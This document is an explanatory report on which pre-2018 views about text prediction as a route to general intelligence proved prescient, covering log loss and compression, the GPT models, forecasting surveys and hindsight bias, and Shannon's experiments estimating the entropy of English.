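# Which pre-2018 views on prediction as a path to general intelligence proved prescient

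## Predicting text: the terms, the models and the question

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and so to whole texts. For decades, language models were parts of other systems. A speech recogniser, for example, needs one to choose between "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach", which sound almost the same but are not equally likely to be said. Mahoney, who maintains a public ranking of text compressors, gives this example in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last revised in 2009. Since 2018, language models have moved from the edge of AI to its centre. The best-known general-purpose systems of the 2020s began as text predictors, and they now write, translate, program and answer exam questions.

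Long before 2018, people argued over whether a machine that learned only to predict text could become generally intelligent. Some expected that it could, and others thought it impossible in principle. Many addressed only part of the question, such as whether statistics can teach grammar. Scoring these views takes some care, since a person can be right that the method would work but wrong about how much text it would need or what kind of machine would do the learning.

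### One sentence, word by word

A language model can read the sentence "She poured the tea." from left to right. Before each word, it divides a total probability of 1 among everything that could come next. After "She poured the", it might give 1/8 to "tea", about as much to "wine", a little less to "milk", and almost nothing to "gravel". The model is scored only on the probability it gave to the actual next word. The score, called the log loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability. In base 2 it is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit to the loss. The probabilities below are invented but plausible.

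| Next piece | Probability the model gave it | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| She | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| poured | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| the | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| tea | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| . | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Whole sentence | 1/8,388,608 | 23 bits |

Multiplying the probabilities gives the model's probability for the whole sentence, and adding the penalties gives the same information in bits. The sentence has 19 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, so the total penalty averages about 1.2 bits per character.

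A model can lose far more by giving the actual next word too little probability than it can gain by giving it more. If the model had given "tea" a probability of 1/4, its penalty would have been one bit smaller. At 1/1,024 the penalty would have been seven bits larger, and at zero it would have been infinite. Over a long text, a model therefore does best by giving each continuation the probability with which it really occurs. Different words require different kinds of information to predict. Simple facts about English word order help a lot with "the", but "tea" is easier to predict for a model that somehow registers which things people pour. This is a reason for suspecting that a very good predictor would have to learn a great deal besides word order.

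For a text of pieces x₁ to xₙ, the total log loss is −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where the bar means "given". Dividing by the number of characters gives bits per character. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that losses should be compared per character because models cut text into pieces differently. Modern models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI, the company that makes the GPT models, gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English. One bit per character is therefore about four bits per token, which is the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/16.

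No predictor can reach zero bits per character on English text, because writers have real choices. The lowest figure any predictor could reach is the entropy of English, which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated around 1950 by having people guess letters.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to compress a text into a file whose size in bits is about the model's total log loss on that text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through a small example with a three-letter alphabet, A, I and X, and the message AIXI.

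The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first letter, so A gets 0 to 0.45, I gets 0.45 to 0.75 and X gets the rest. The message begins with A, so the sender keeps 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives probabilities of 0.2 to another A, 0.6 to I and 0.2 to X. The second letter is I, so the sender divides the kept interval in those proportions and keeps I's share, 0.09 to 0.36. Repeating this for the last two letters leaves 0.322 to 0.341. The sender transmits the shortest string of binary digits that, read as a binary fraction, stays inside that interval whatever digits follow. Here that is 0101010, which takes seven bits, compared with 32 for four ordinary one-byte characters. A receiver with the same model recovers the letters by making the same divisions in the same order.

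The width of the final stretch, 0.019, is the probability the model gave to the message. Its log loss is about 5.7 bits, and the code is 7 bits long, which is the log loss rounded up, plus one. By the same rule, "She poured the tea." would take 24 bits. The overhead is always less than two bits, which hardly matters for long texts, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) treats the length of the code as the model's summed log loss. Because the two are nearly equal, training a language model to predict better is the same as training it to compress better.

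Conversely, any compressor can be used as a predictor by trying each possible continuation and giving the most probability to the one that lengthens the compressed file least. Delétang and colleagues used this method with gzip, a standard compression program, to continue a passage about the House of Lords. It produced near-gibberish, while Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, produced plausible sentences about life peers.

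The receiver also needs the model to decompress the text. In the same study, Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. With the model included, the total is about fourteen times the size of the original file. The model adds less per character as the amount of text grows, but when its size is counted, a model can predict text well and still compress it poorly.

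### The GPT models

The test cases are OpenAI's GPT models. Each is a transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that lets each position in a text draw on all the earlier ones.

GPT-1 came out in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained the network to predict the next token in a collection of books. This was useful preparation for other tasks, but the network still needed separate training on labelled examples of each one. After that training, it beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks.

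In February 2019 OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters "trained simply to predict the next word" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It began to answer questions, summarise and translate with no training on those tasks. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gave it documents followed by questions, and it matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the roughly 127,000 training examples that came with the test. Its scores still fell well short of the best specialised programs, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It also set a record for predicting text on a standard sample of Wikipedia, with 0.93 bits per character, down from 0.99.

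GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. It was built in much the same way as its predecessor but was better at picking up a task from its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) calls this in-context learning. The user writes an instruction or a few worked examples, and the model does the next case with no change to its parameters. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score equalled or beat those of systems trained specially for the test under the same conditions. GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic and use a made-up word after seeing one definition, but it did badly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

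GPT-4, released in 2023, accepted images as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4* reports that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 still made up facts and did not learn from experience once in use. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits OpenAI with stating these limitations openly.

### From predictor to assistant

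Learning to predict text is the first and largest stage of training, known as pre-training. After this stage, a model continues whatever document it is given. Given a question, it is likely to continue with either an answer or another question, since many documents are lists of questions. OpenAI notes that the pre-trained GPT-4 needs a carefully written prompt even to respond to a question with an answer. Post-training then uses examples, human ratings or checked answers to turn the predictor into an assistant.

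*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of post-training that OpenAI applied to GPT-3. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI trained the model on these. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of many prompts, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, with the second network's score as the reward. Raters preferred the outputs of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

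OpenAI reported that GPT-4's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pre-training, and that later training on human ratings did not raise its exam scores (without special effort, it lowered them). That is one company's judgement of a 2023 model, and reinforcement learning has since played a much larger part in training. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 are the clearest tests of old claims about prediction because they had only pre-training. The public version of GPT-4 had learned from text, images and human ratings, so its successes are harder to attribute to any one of them.

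As of December 2026, GPT-4 is several generations behind. The strongest models from OpenAI and its rivals work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Sceptical claims that were true of GPT-4 therefore need to be checked against these newer models.

### General intelligence, the cut-off and the claimants

Some definitions of "general intelligence" require consciousness, a body or human ways of thinking. This report uses a less demanding one: competence across many tasks without separate training for each. GPT-1 mostly fails this standard because it needed labelled data for each task, while GPT-3 meets a good part of it. It can be hard to tell which tasks a model was not trained for, because a web-sized collection of text contains translations, quizzes and solved sums, and so may include thousands of examples of a task without anyone intending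 it. Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. This report counts both as competence.

The cut-off for claims is the end of 2017, six months before GPT-1. The transformer already existed, but nobody had yet shown what one could do after training on thousands of books. From mid-2018, writers could draw on such results. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3, argues that simple networks become intelligent given enough data and computing power. It credits the idea to a few much earlier pioneers, who held this view without GPT-3 as evidence.

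The people discussed here fall roughly into five groups. Shannon treated English as a source of partly predictable symbols and measured how well people predict them. Advocates of compression tests, such as Mahoney, held that a program that could compress text as well as people can predict it would have solved a central problem of AI. Statistical language researchers built predictors for speech recognition and translation, usually with narrower ambitions. Sceptics who followed the linguist Noam Chomsky or built symbolic AI from explicit rules doubted that word statistics could yield grammar, meaning or common sense. Writers on AI risk asked what a very capable machine would do, and tended to picture an agent with goals more than a program that completes documents.

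### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Many writers conflate the claims that prediction measures intelligence, that it produces intelligence, and that it is what intelligence is. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim about measurement has the most direct support. Huang and colleagues measured the bits per character that 31 public language models needed on recent text they were unlikely to have seen, and compared this with the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area, so models that needed fewer bits scored higher, almost in a straight line. But all 31 were already competent models built by text prediction, so the result compares predictors with each other and is weak evidence about other kinds of mind. A good measure also need not be a cause. Vocabulary size correlates with general ability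 in people, but few people would expect drilling word lists to make a child cleverer all round.

The claim that prediction produces intelligence is causal, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 are close to a direct experiment on it. *The Scaling Hypothesis* proposes that the simplest way for a network to predict the sums in a small collection of text is to store them. A very large collection contains too many sums to store, and at some point the simplest way to predict them all is to learn a procedure for addition. If this is right, prediction could produce intelligence with a trillion words of training text but not with a million. The amount of data therefore matters a lot in judging people who wrote when a million words was a large collection.

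The identity claim is the boldest. Mahoney argues that ideal text compression would amount to passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. People understand language well but are very bad at compressing it, which seems to count against the claim. Mahoney replies that people have the hard part, a sense of which sentences are likely, and lack only the exact bookkeeping that turns probabilities into codes. Yet he also calls it an open question whether a program can learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. One can therefore hold that a perfect predictor of text would be intelligent and still doubt that reading text is enough to build one.

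## How to score an old claim without hindsight

Separating these claims helps, but a modern reader still knows the outcome. Knowing an outcome makes people overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) describes an experiment in which students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated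 how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

Students who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four possible outcomes each. In all 24 cases, students who were told that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. Those who had read that the British won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers learned caution after early defeats.

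Fischhoff then told new students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who had not been told. When he asked others to guess what the students who had not been told had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. This last task is the closest to judging an old forecast, since the judge has to work out what an informed person could have expected at the time.

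Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success in 2021, with 890 people and a sizeable effect, and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. The other has a nearly identical summary and may describe the same sample. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain for short stories about strangers, but psychologists have also found the bias in many real settings. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, while helping them reconstruct an earlier point of view might. Resolving to be fair to the people of 1995 is therefore probably not enough, and a fixed procedure has a better chance.

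### How vague claims collect credit

Loose wording makes the problem worse, because a reader who knows the outcome can pick whichever meaning fits. For example, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued from 2008 over whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. The collected text is about 700 pages long. In 2023 a reviewer searched it for predictions that events had since tested, and asked of each one whose view would have left a believer more surprised by the following years.

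Only five predictions had a fairly clear result. Yudkowsky did better on two. He saw no promise in Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, and expected AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains. Hanson did better on three. He expected that AI systems would share what they had learned, that improvements to one would carry over to others, and that progress would depend heavily on computing power. Some readers disputed even these verdicts.

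The reviewer thought two further predictions were too unclear to award to either side. The first was Yudkowsky's claim that only a few insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. GPT-3 supports him if he meant that a simple design would turn out to be very general, but the reviewer thought Hanson was closer if he meant that progress would come from a few discoveries rather than hundreds of refinements. The second was about how much an AI would need civilisation's accumulated knowledge, which is the closest any of the seven comes to the question of learning from text. Hanson thought this knowledge was vital, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could skip much of it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky's view, since in 2017 it learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, but GPT-4 supports Hanson's because it learned from a large share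 of everything people have written.

Authors also restate their old views. Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without having a special brain region for it, and said that GPT-3 had borne this out. The reviewer searched the debate for the argument and did not find it. Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere, but we can't score it without the original wording. The same caution applies to Jürgen Schmidhuber's claims to have had key ideas about neural networks first, and to Mahoney's later claim of success for compression. Admirers restate old views too, so an essay such as *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which credits a few early pioneers, needs checking against what those pioneers wrote.

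A forecast may also be remembered only because it happened to come true. If fifty people each name a different year between 1991 and 2040 for the first machine that can hold a conversation, and it arrives in that period, one of them will be exactly right and will seem to have had special insight. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is a harder case. Scott Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI* (2023), counts him among the few who foresaw the rise of neural networks, but says that Kurzweil made so many other absurdly precise forecasts that a sound method seemed out of the question. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, commented under the essay that he too doubts Kurzweil's reasoning, yet trusts Kurzweil's predictions more than his own because so many have come true. Both reactions are reasonable, and a count of all Kurzweil's forecasts, including the forgotten ones, would settle the matter.

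The easiest way to get credit for a prediction is to say afterward that the result didn't surprise you. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky replied that this was not enough, and that a forecaster needs to "say it in advance, ideally where other people can see". He gave some credit for doing this with GPT-2 and GPT-3 to Dario Amodei, who was a research leader at OpenAI when it built them. Christiano was equally impatient with track records "imagined in hindsight" and pressed for numbers.

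Yudkowsky and Christiano found a test of their views in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025. Christiano started below 4% and moved to 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had, so his log loss, the measure used to score language models, was at least one bit lower. That is modest evidence about who understands AI better, but their argument over GPT-3 produced no evidence of this kind.

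Sceptics can also earn easy credit. As Yudkowsky pointed out, someone who says every year that a feat is more than five years away will be right until the last few years before it happens.

### Five steps

The verdicts that follow all rest on the same procedure.

1. Quote the claim as its author wrote it, with its date. A later summary, even by the same author, is evidence only of what the author thought later.
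2. Ask what the claim ruled out. "Machines will one day learn language" rules out almost nothing. "No statistical model can learn grammar" rules out a great deal, so events can refute it.
3. Compare it with what informed people expected at the time. Being right along with everyone else earns little.
4. Score direction, scale, modality and mechanism separately. Did the predicted outcome occur? How much data did it take? Was the data text, images or action? How did the machine produce the result?
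5. Where the author was silent on one of these, enter "no claim was made", which is neither a hit nor a miss.

The fifth step matters most for famous names, since readers tend to fill a pioneer's silences with whatever happened next.

### Legg's forecast of a proto-AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a forecast that is unusually easy to check. On 31 December 2011 he repeated his prediction for human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), a probability curve that peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. He also expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", which he defined as a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language abilities, all "essentially learnt rather than preprogrammed". It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. The deadline was the end of 2019, ten months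 after OpenAI introduced GPT-2.

Legg's forecast was bolder than his peers'. A curve of the kind he described, with that peak and mean, reaches a 50% chance in about 2027. In Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey of experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040, even though the test was only that a machine could do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

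| What Legg specified | GPT-2 alone | All learned systems at the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One system | Yes | No |
| Basic vision | No | Yes |
| Basic sound processing | No | Yes |
| Basic movement control | No | In rudimentary form |
| Basic language abilities | Yes | Yes |
| Learnt, not preprogrammed | Yes | Yes |
| Simple problems, including new ones | Partly | Partly |

A strict reader notes that Legg wrote of "a system", so one machine has to pass every row. GPT-2 had only one of the four abilities and nobody had built a machine with all four, so the forecast failed. A generous reader looks at the last column and notes that the parts existed, that all of them were learnt, and that hardly anyone had tried to join them. In 2022 DeepMind joined most of them in Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play video games and move a robot arm. The generous reader concludes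 that Legg was right but about two and a half years early. The strict reader can answer that Gato did not process sound. The two agree on the facts and differ only over how much the word "system" should count. Legg's own definition supports the strict reader on the deadline.

Scoring the parts separately makes the verdict somewhat less contentious. Legg was right about direction, since learned systems did become much more general. He made no claim about scale, because he did not mention amounts of data. Modality is arguable. He pictured sight, hearing, movement and language together, whereas GPT-2 picked up its range of tasks from text alone, but he was listing what the finished system could do, not what it would learn from. He was right about mechanism, since he said the abilities would be learnt, and they were. He made no claim about predicting text, so he gets no credit for foreseeing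 the route GPT-2 took.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) provides the best baseline for language tasks. It reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, about a fifth of those contacted. Respondents estimated when each of 32 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose. Half named the year by which the chance of feasibility would reach a given level, and the other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years.

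The two methods often gave different answers, though they should agree. For a good high-school history essay, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives a median of seven years to a 50% chance of success by the first method, but a median chance of only 25% within ten years by the second. Grace and colleagues combined the two and arrived at 2026. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), scored the survey using only the first method, which gave a median of 2023, and called the essay forecast exactly right.

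| Task | Even odds, asked for a year | Even odds, both methods combined | Done, on Alexander's scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 |
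| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 2024 | Not by early 2023 |
| Provide telephone banking | 2022 | 2024 | Not by early 2023 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 2046 | 2049 | Not by early 2023 |

Even deciding which tasks are complete takes judgement. In February 2023, another scorer counted the essay task as not yet done for lack of evidence that a machine-written essay had earned high marks.

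The 2016 panel's good record may have been partly luck. Of the 32 tasks, Alexander found six that came earlier than its median forecast and six that came later. But when the survey team asked the same questions in the summer of 2022, the new panel did badly. It expected championship-level poker in 2027, although a program had already achieved it in 2019. For five tasks that ChatGPT would manage about three months later, it gave median waits of four to ten years. Alexander suspects that researchers tend to give a stock answer, such as five to ten years for anything of medium difficulty, whenever they are asked.

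Its forecasts for mathematics were also far too late. The combined median was 2059 for AI routinely proving publishable theorems, and 2050 for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. But AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest, in 2025.

Expectations about general ability were even less firm. Grace and colleagues found forecasts of a 50% chance within 45 years that machines would beat people at every task, but within 122 years that they could do every job, which is nearly the same thing. After GPT-4, opinion moved fast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports a 50% chance by 2047 for every task, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found a year before.

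The 2016 survey is a much better baseline for dates than for methods, because nobody asked the respondents whether text prediction would lead to general intelligence. The closest questions were about the previous decade. The median respondent thought that progress would have been 50% smaller if computing costs had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold, 50% smaller with half the progress in algorithms, and 40% smaller with half the effort on training data. A writer who said before 2017 that data and computing power mattered a lot therefore held a common view, and stood out only by saying how much they mattered or what they would produce.

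### An admission of error

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, judged his old forecast more strictly than he had to. In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he said that he knew of no principle against superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. Strictly speaking, this ruled out almost nothing, so a lenient scorer could excuse it. Aaronson later pointed out that Yudkowsky had not expected progress to come from scaling up neural networks either, and that he himself still knew of no principle by which he should have predicted it. But he called himself wrong anyway, because he had treated his ignorance as a reason to assume that things would stay much as they were, and had put the burden of proof only on people who expected a dramatic change.

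Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, replied with an example of a more definite error. He wrote that around 2010, researchers thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory suggested such progress was impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. That view was wrong because it ruled out progress that has since happened.

Aaronson also recalled thinking in 2014 that a chatbot trained on all the text on the internet should be far better than the chatbots of the day. He assumed that the experts had some good reason for not trying it. OpenAI did something close to this a few years later. But he wrote down the idea in 2023, and memory is unreliable here. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Asked afterwards, they remembered giving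 higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. Without a record from 2014, Aaronson's idea is scored as no claim made.

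## Shannon's guessing experiment and human-level prediction

Shannon's views on predicting English are easier to assess than a forecast someone recalled afterwards, because he published them in two papers, in 1948 and 1951. Later writers have read a good deal into both.

### Imitating English by chance

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory, treats a source of messages as a process that picks symbols one at a time, with probabilities that usually depend on the symbols already picked. Shannon called this a stochastic process and gave English, German and Chinese as examples. He then wrote out samples to show how close such a process could come to English. When all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the sample began XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ. When each letter depended on the two before it, the sample contained near-words such as GROCID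 and PONDENOME. When he chose whole words, each according to the word before it, the sample included "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

Shannon made these samples by hand. He opened a book at random and copied a word, then turned to another page, read until he met that word again and copied the one that followed it. Repeating this chose each word about as often as it follows the previous one in print. He noticed that the samples stayed coherent over roughly twice the range of context used to construct them, and wrote that the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage". He concluded that a "sufficiently complex stochastic process" can adequately represent a discrete source, meaning one that produces separate symbols. Written English is such a source, so a complicated enough process of weighted chance could imitate it well.

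### The guessing game

The same counts give a first measure of how predictable English is. A predictor that treats all 27 symbols as equally likely needs 4.76 bits for each. Letter frequencies lower this to 4.03 bits, pair frequencies to 3.32 and triple frequencies to 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so for *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) he used a person instead, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language "possesses, implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language", including its idioms, clichés and grammar.

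The subject guessed the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, was told the correct one, and then guessed the next with the text so far in view. In one passage, the subject got 89 of 129 letters and spaces (69%) right on the first guess. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text can continue in more ways.

Shannon then copied the passage with a dash wherever the guess had been right and the correct letter wherever it had been wrong. The new line holds exactly as much information as the original, although it looks as if it holds much less. Suppose the subject has an identical twin, "mathematically, not just biologically identical", who always makes the same guesses. The twin's guess must be right at each dash, and the line supplies the letter everywhere else, so the twin can rebuild the passage. The twin has the same role as the receiver's copy of the model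 in arithmetic coding. Shannon also drew a communication system with an identical prediction device at each end.

In a second version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Out of 102 letters and spaces, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, 3 took three, 2 took four, 2 took five, and 8 took more. He found that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry generally gave somewhat worse scores than ordinary literary prose.

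Shannon's estimates come from a larger set of trials on *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. He took 100 samples and varied how many letters the subject could see from 0 to 14, then ran a similar test with 100 letters. The subject could use a dictionary and frequency tables. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that Shannon's wife, Mary, was the only subject. In his acknowledgements, Shannon also thanks B. M. Oliver for help with the experiments.

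### From guesses to bits

Write qᵢ for the share of letters that the subject found on guess i, and F for the entropy of the next letter given the letters already known. Shannon proved that, for a guesser who always tries the likeliest letter first,

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The right-hand side is the log loss of a predictor that uses the same probabilities for its ranked guesses in every passage, based on how often each rank was correct overall. With 100 letters known, the first guess by Shannon's subject was right 80% of the time, so this predictor always gives its first choice a probability of 0.80, its second choice 0.07, and so on. Adjusting these probabilities to suit each passage could only lower the loss, so the entropy cannot be higher than this. The left-hand side is the lowest entropy that fits the same guess counts. It assumes that, at every guess, some number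 of letters are equally likely and the rest are impossible.

The terms on the left can be grouped by guess number. The share of letters found on guess i is then multiplied by i log₂ i − (i − 1) log₂(i − 1) bits, which is 0 for the first guess and 2 for the second. Shannon's column for 100 known letters gives the following results.

| Guess that found the letter | Letters out of 100 | Adds to upper bound | Adds to lower bound |
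|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.258 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.269 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.152 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.186 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.113 | 0.078 |
| 7, 9, 12 and 14 | 1 each | 0.266 | 0.188 |
| Total | 100 | 1.24 bits | 0.65 bits |

Shannon smoothed the rare counts before calculating, and reported an upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter and a lower bound of 0.6. The choice of smoothing matters because only 13 letters took more than two guesses. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, smoothed the same counts differently and got 1.43 and 0.68.

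The 0.6 lower bound is also weaker than it looks, because the proof assumes an ideal guesser and people don't guess ideally. Shannon knew this, but judged from rough calculations that another error more than offset it. Still, if a person guesses poorly, a better predictor can in principle go below the lower bound calculated from those guesses.

### What Shannon claimed

Shannon's 1948 remark holds up well. It implied that some process of weighted chance could reproduce all the structure of written English, although "sufficiently complex" left him plenty of room. A GPT model is a stochastic process in exactly his sense, since it picks each token with probabilities that depend on the earlier ones. He was therefore right about the direction. On mechanism, he was right that the probabilities should depend on what came before, but he didn't say how a machine might learn them. On scale, he said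 only that the work would soon become enormous. He made no claim about whether text alone would be enough for anything beyond imitating text.

In 1951 Shannon estimated from one person's guesses that structure over about 100 letters brings English down to "something of the order of one bit per letter". He added that longer structure, over paragraphs and chapters, might lower the figure further. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested both points with four modern language models on web text. With 100 characters of context, the models' losses fell within Shannon's bounds. The losses kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context measured. Poems were harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and Shannon had also found poetry harder to predict.

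Neither paper makes a claim about general intelligence or mentions machines becoming intelligent by learning to predict. The prediction devices in Shannon's diagram are parts of a communication system, and the 1948 paper begins by setting meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem.

The recent essay *The 75% Ghost*, subtitled "How Claude Shannon Predicted the Limits of AI in 1950", claims that Shannon essentially described softmax, the step in which a network turns its scores into probabilities. But the subject in Shannon's experiment only ranked letters, without giving their probabilities. The essay also treats one bit per letter as a strict minimum, which Shannon did not, and modern models have gone below it. Another essay, *Forecasting progress in language models*, uses Shannon's entropy to consider when a human-level language model might arrive. That is a reasonable use of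 his measure, though Shannon did not ask that question.

### Better measurements of people

Ranking loses information about confidence. Someone who is certain that the next letter is E and someone who slightly prefers E to A both guess E, although their log losses would differ a lot. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King instead had each subject bet by dividing a stake among all 27 symbols, so the winnings revealed the probabilities directly. Twelve people predicted text from the same Jefferson biography. As Teahan and Cleary (1996) note in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, this brought the upper estimate to 1.25 bits. Individual estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90.

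Mahoney points out that people who bet give unlikely events too much probability, which raises the entropy estimate. When Ren and colleagues tried the betting method online, most subjects gave up before finishing. They therefore went back to Shannon's game with a larger sample, using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to collect 172,954 predictions from 683 people on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. By fitting a curve to the results, they estimated the entropy with unlimited context at about 1.22 bits. Their analysis suggests that a stable estimate may need as many as 1,000 predictions for each context length, ten times what Shannon had, and that smaller samples can make English look more predictable than it is.

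Even this figure depends on whose guesses are counted, so a claim that a machine has reached human level needs to specify which humans. Ren and colleagues dropped the worst half of their sessions, which lowered the result by about 0.2 bits. For *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) ran the game with 184 volunteers and got 1.20 bits after dropping the worst 65%. Keeping nearly everyone would have given 1.83, and dropping 80% would have given 0.90.

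### Machines on the same scale

In the 1990s, people were clearly better than machines at predicting text. Kontoyiannis, then at Stanford, opened a paper from around 1996 by asking what makes humans so much more efficient than machines at estimating entropy. In February 2019, Radford and colleagues reported that GPT-2 reached 0.98 bits per character on text8, a sample of Wikipedia reduced to lower-case letters and spaces, down from the previous best of 1.08. In 2023, *LLMZip* reported 0.71 on text8 for Meta's LLaMA-7B.

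| Predictor | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| One person guessing, 1951 | Jefferson biography, 27 symbols | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Twelve people betting, combined, 1978 | Jefferson biography, 27 symbols | 1.25 |
| Online guessers, 2019 | *Wall Street Journal*, 27 symbols | 1.22 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Wikipedia, 27 symbols | 0.98 |
| LLaMA-7B, 2023 | Wikipedia, 27 symbols | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-7B, 2023 | 1924 book put online in 2023 | 0.84 |
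| Volunteers, 2026 | Ukrainian news, 34 symbols | 0.60 to 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 2026 | The same Ukrainian sentences | 0.72 |

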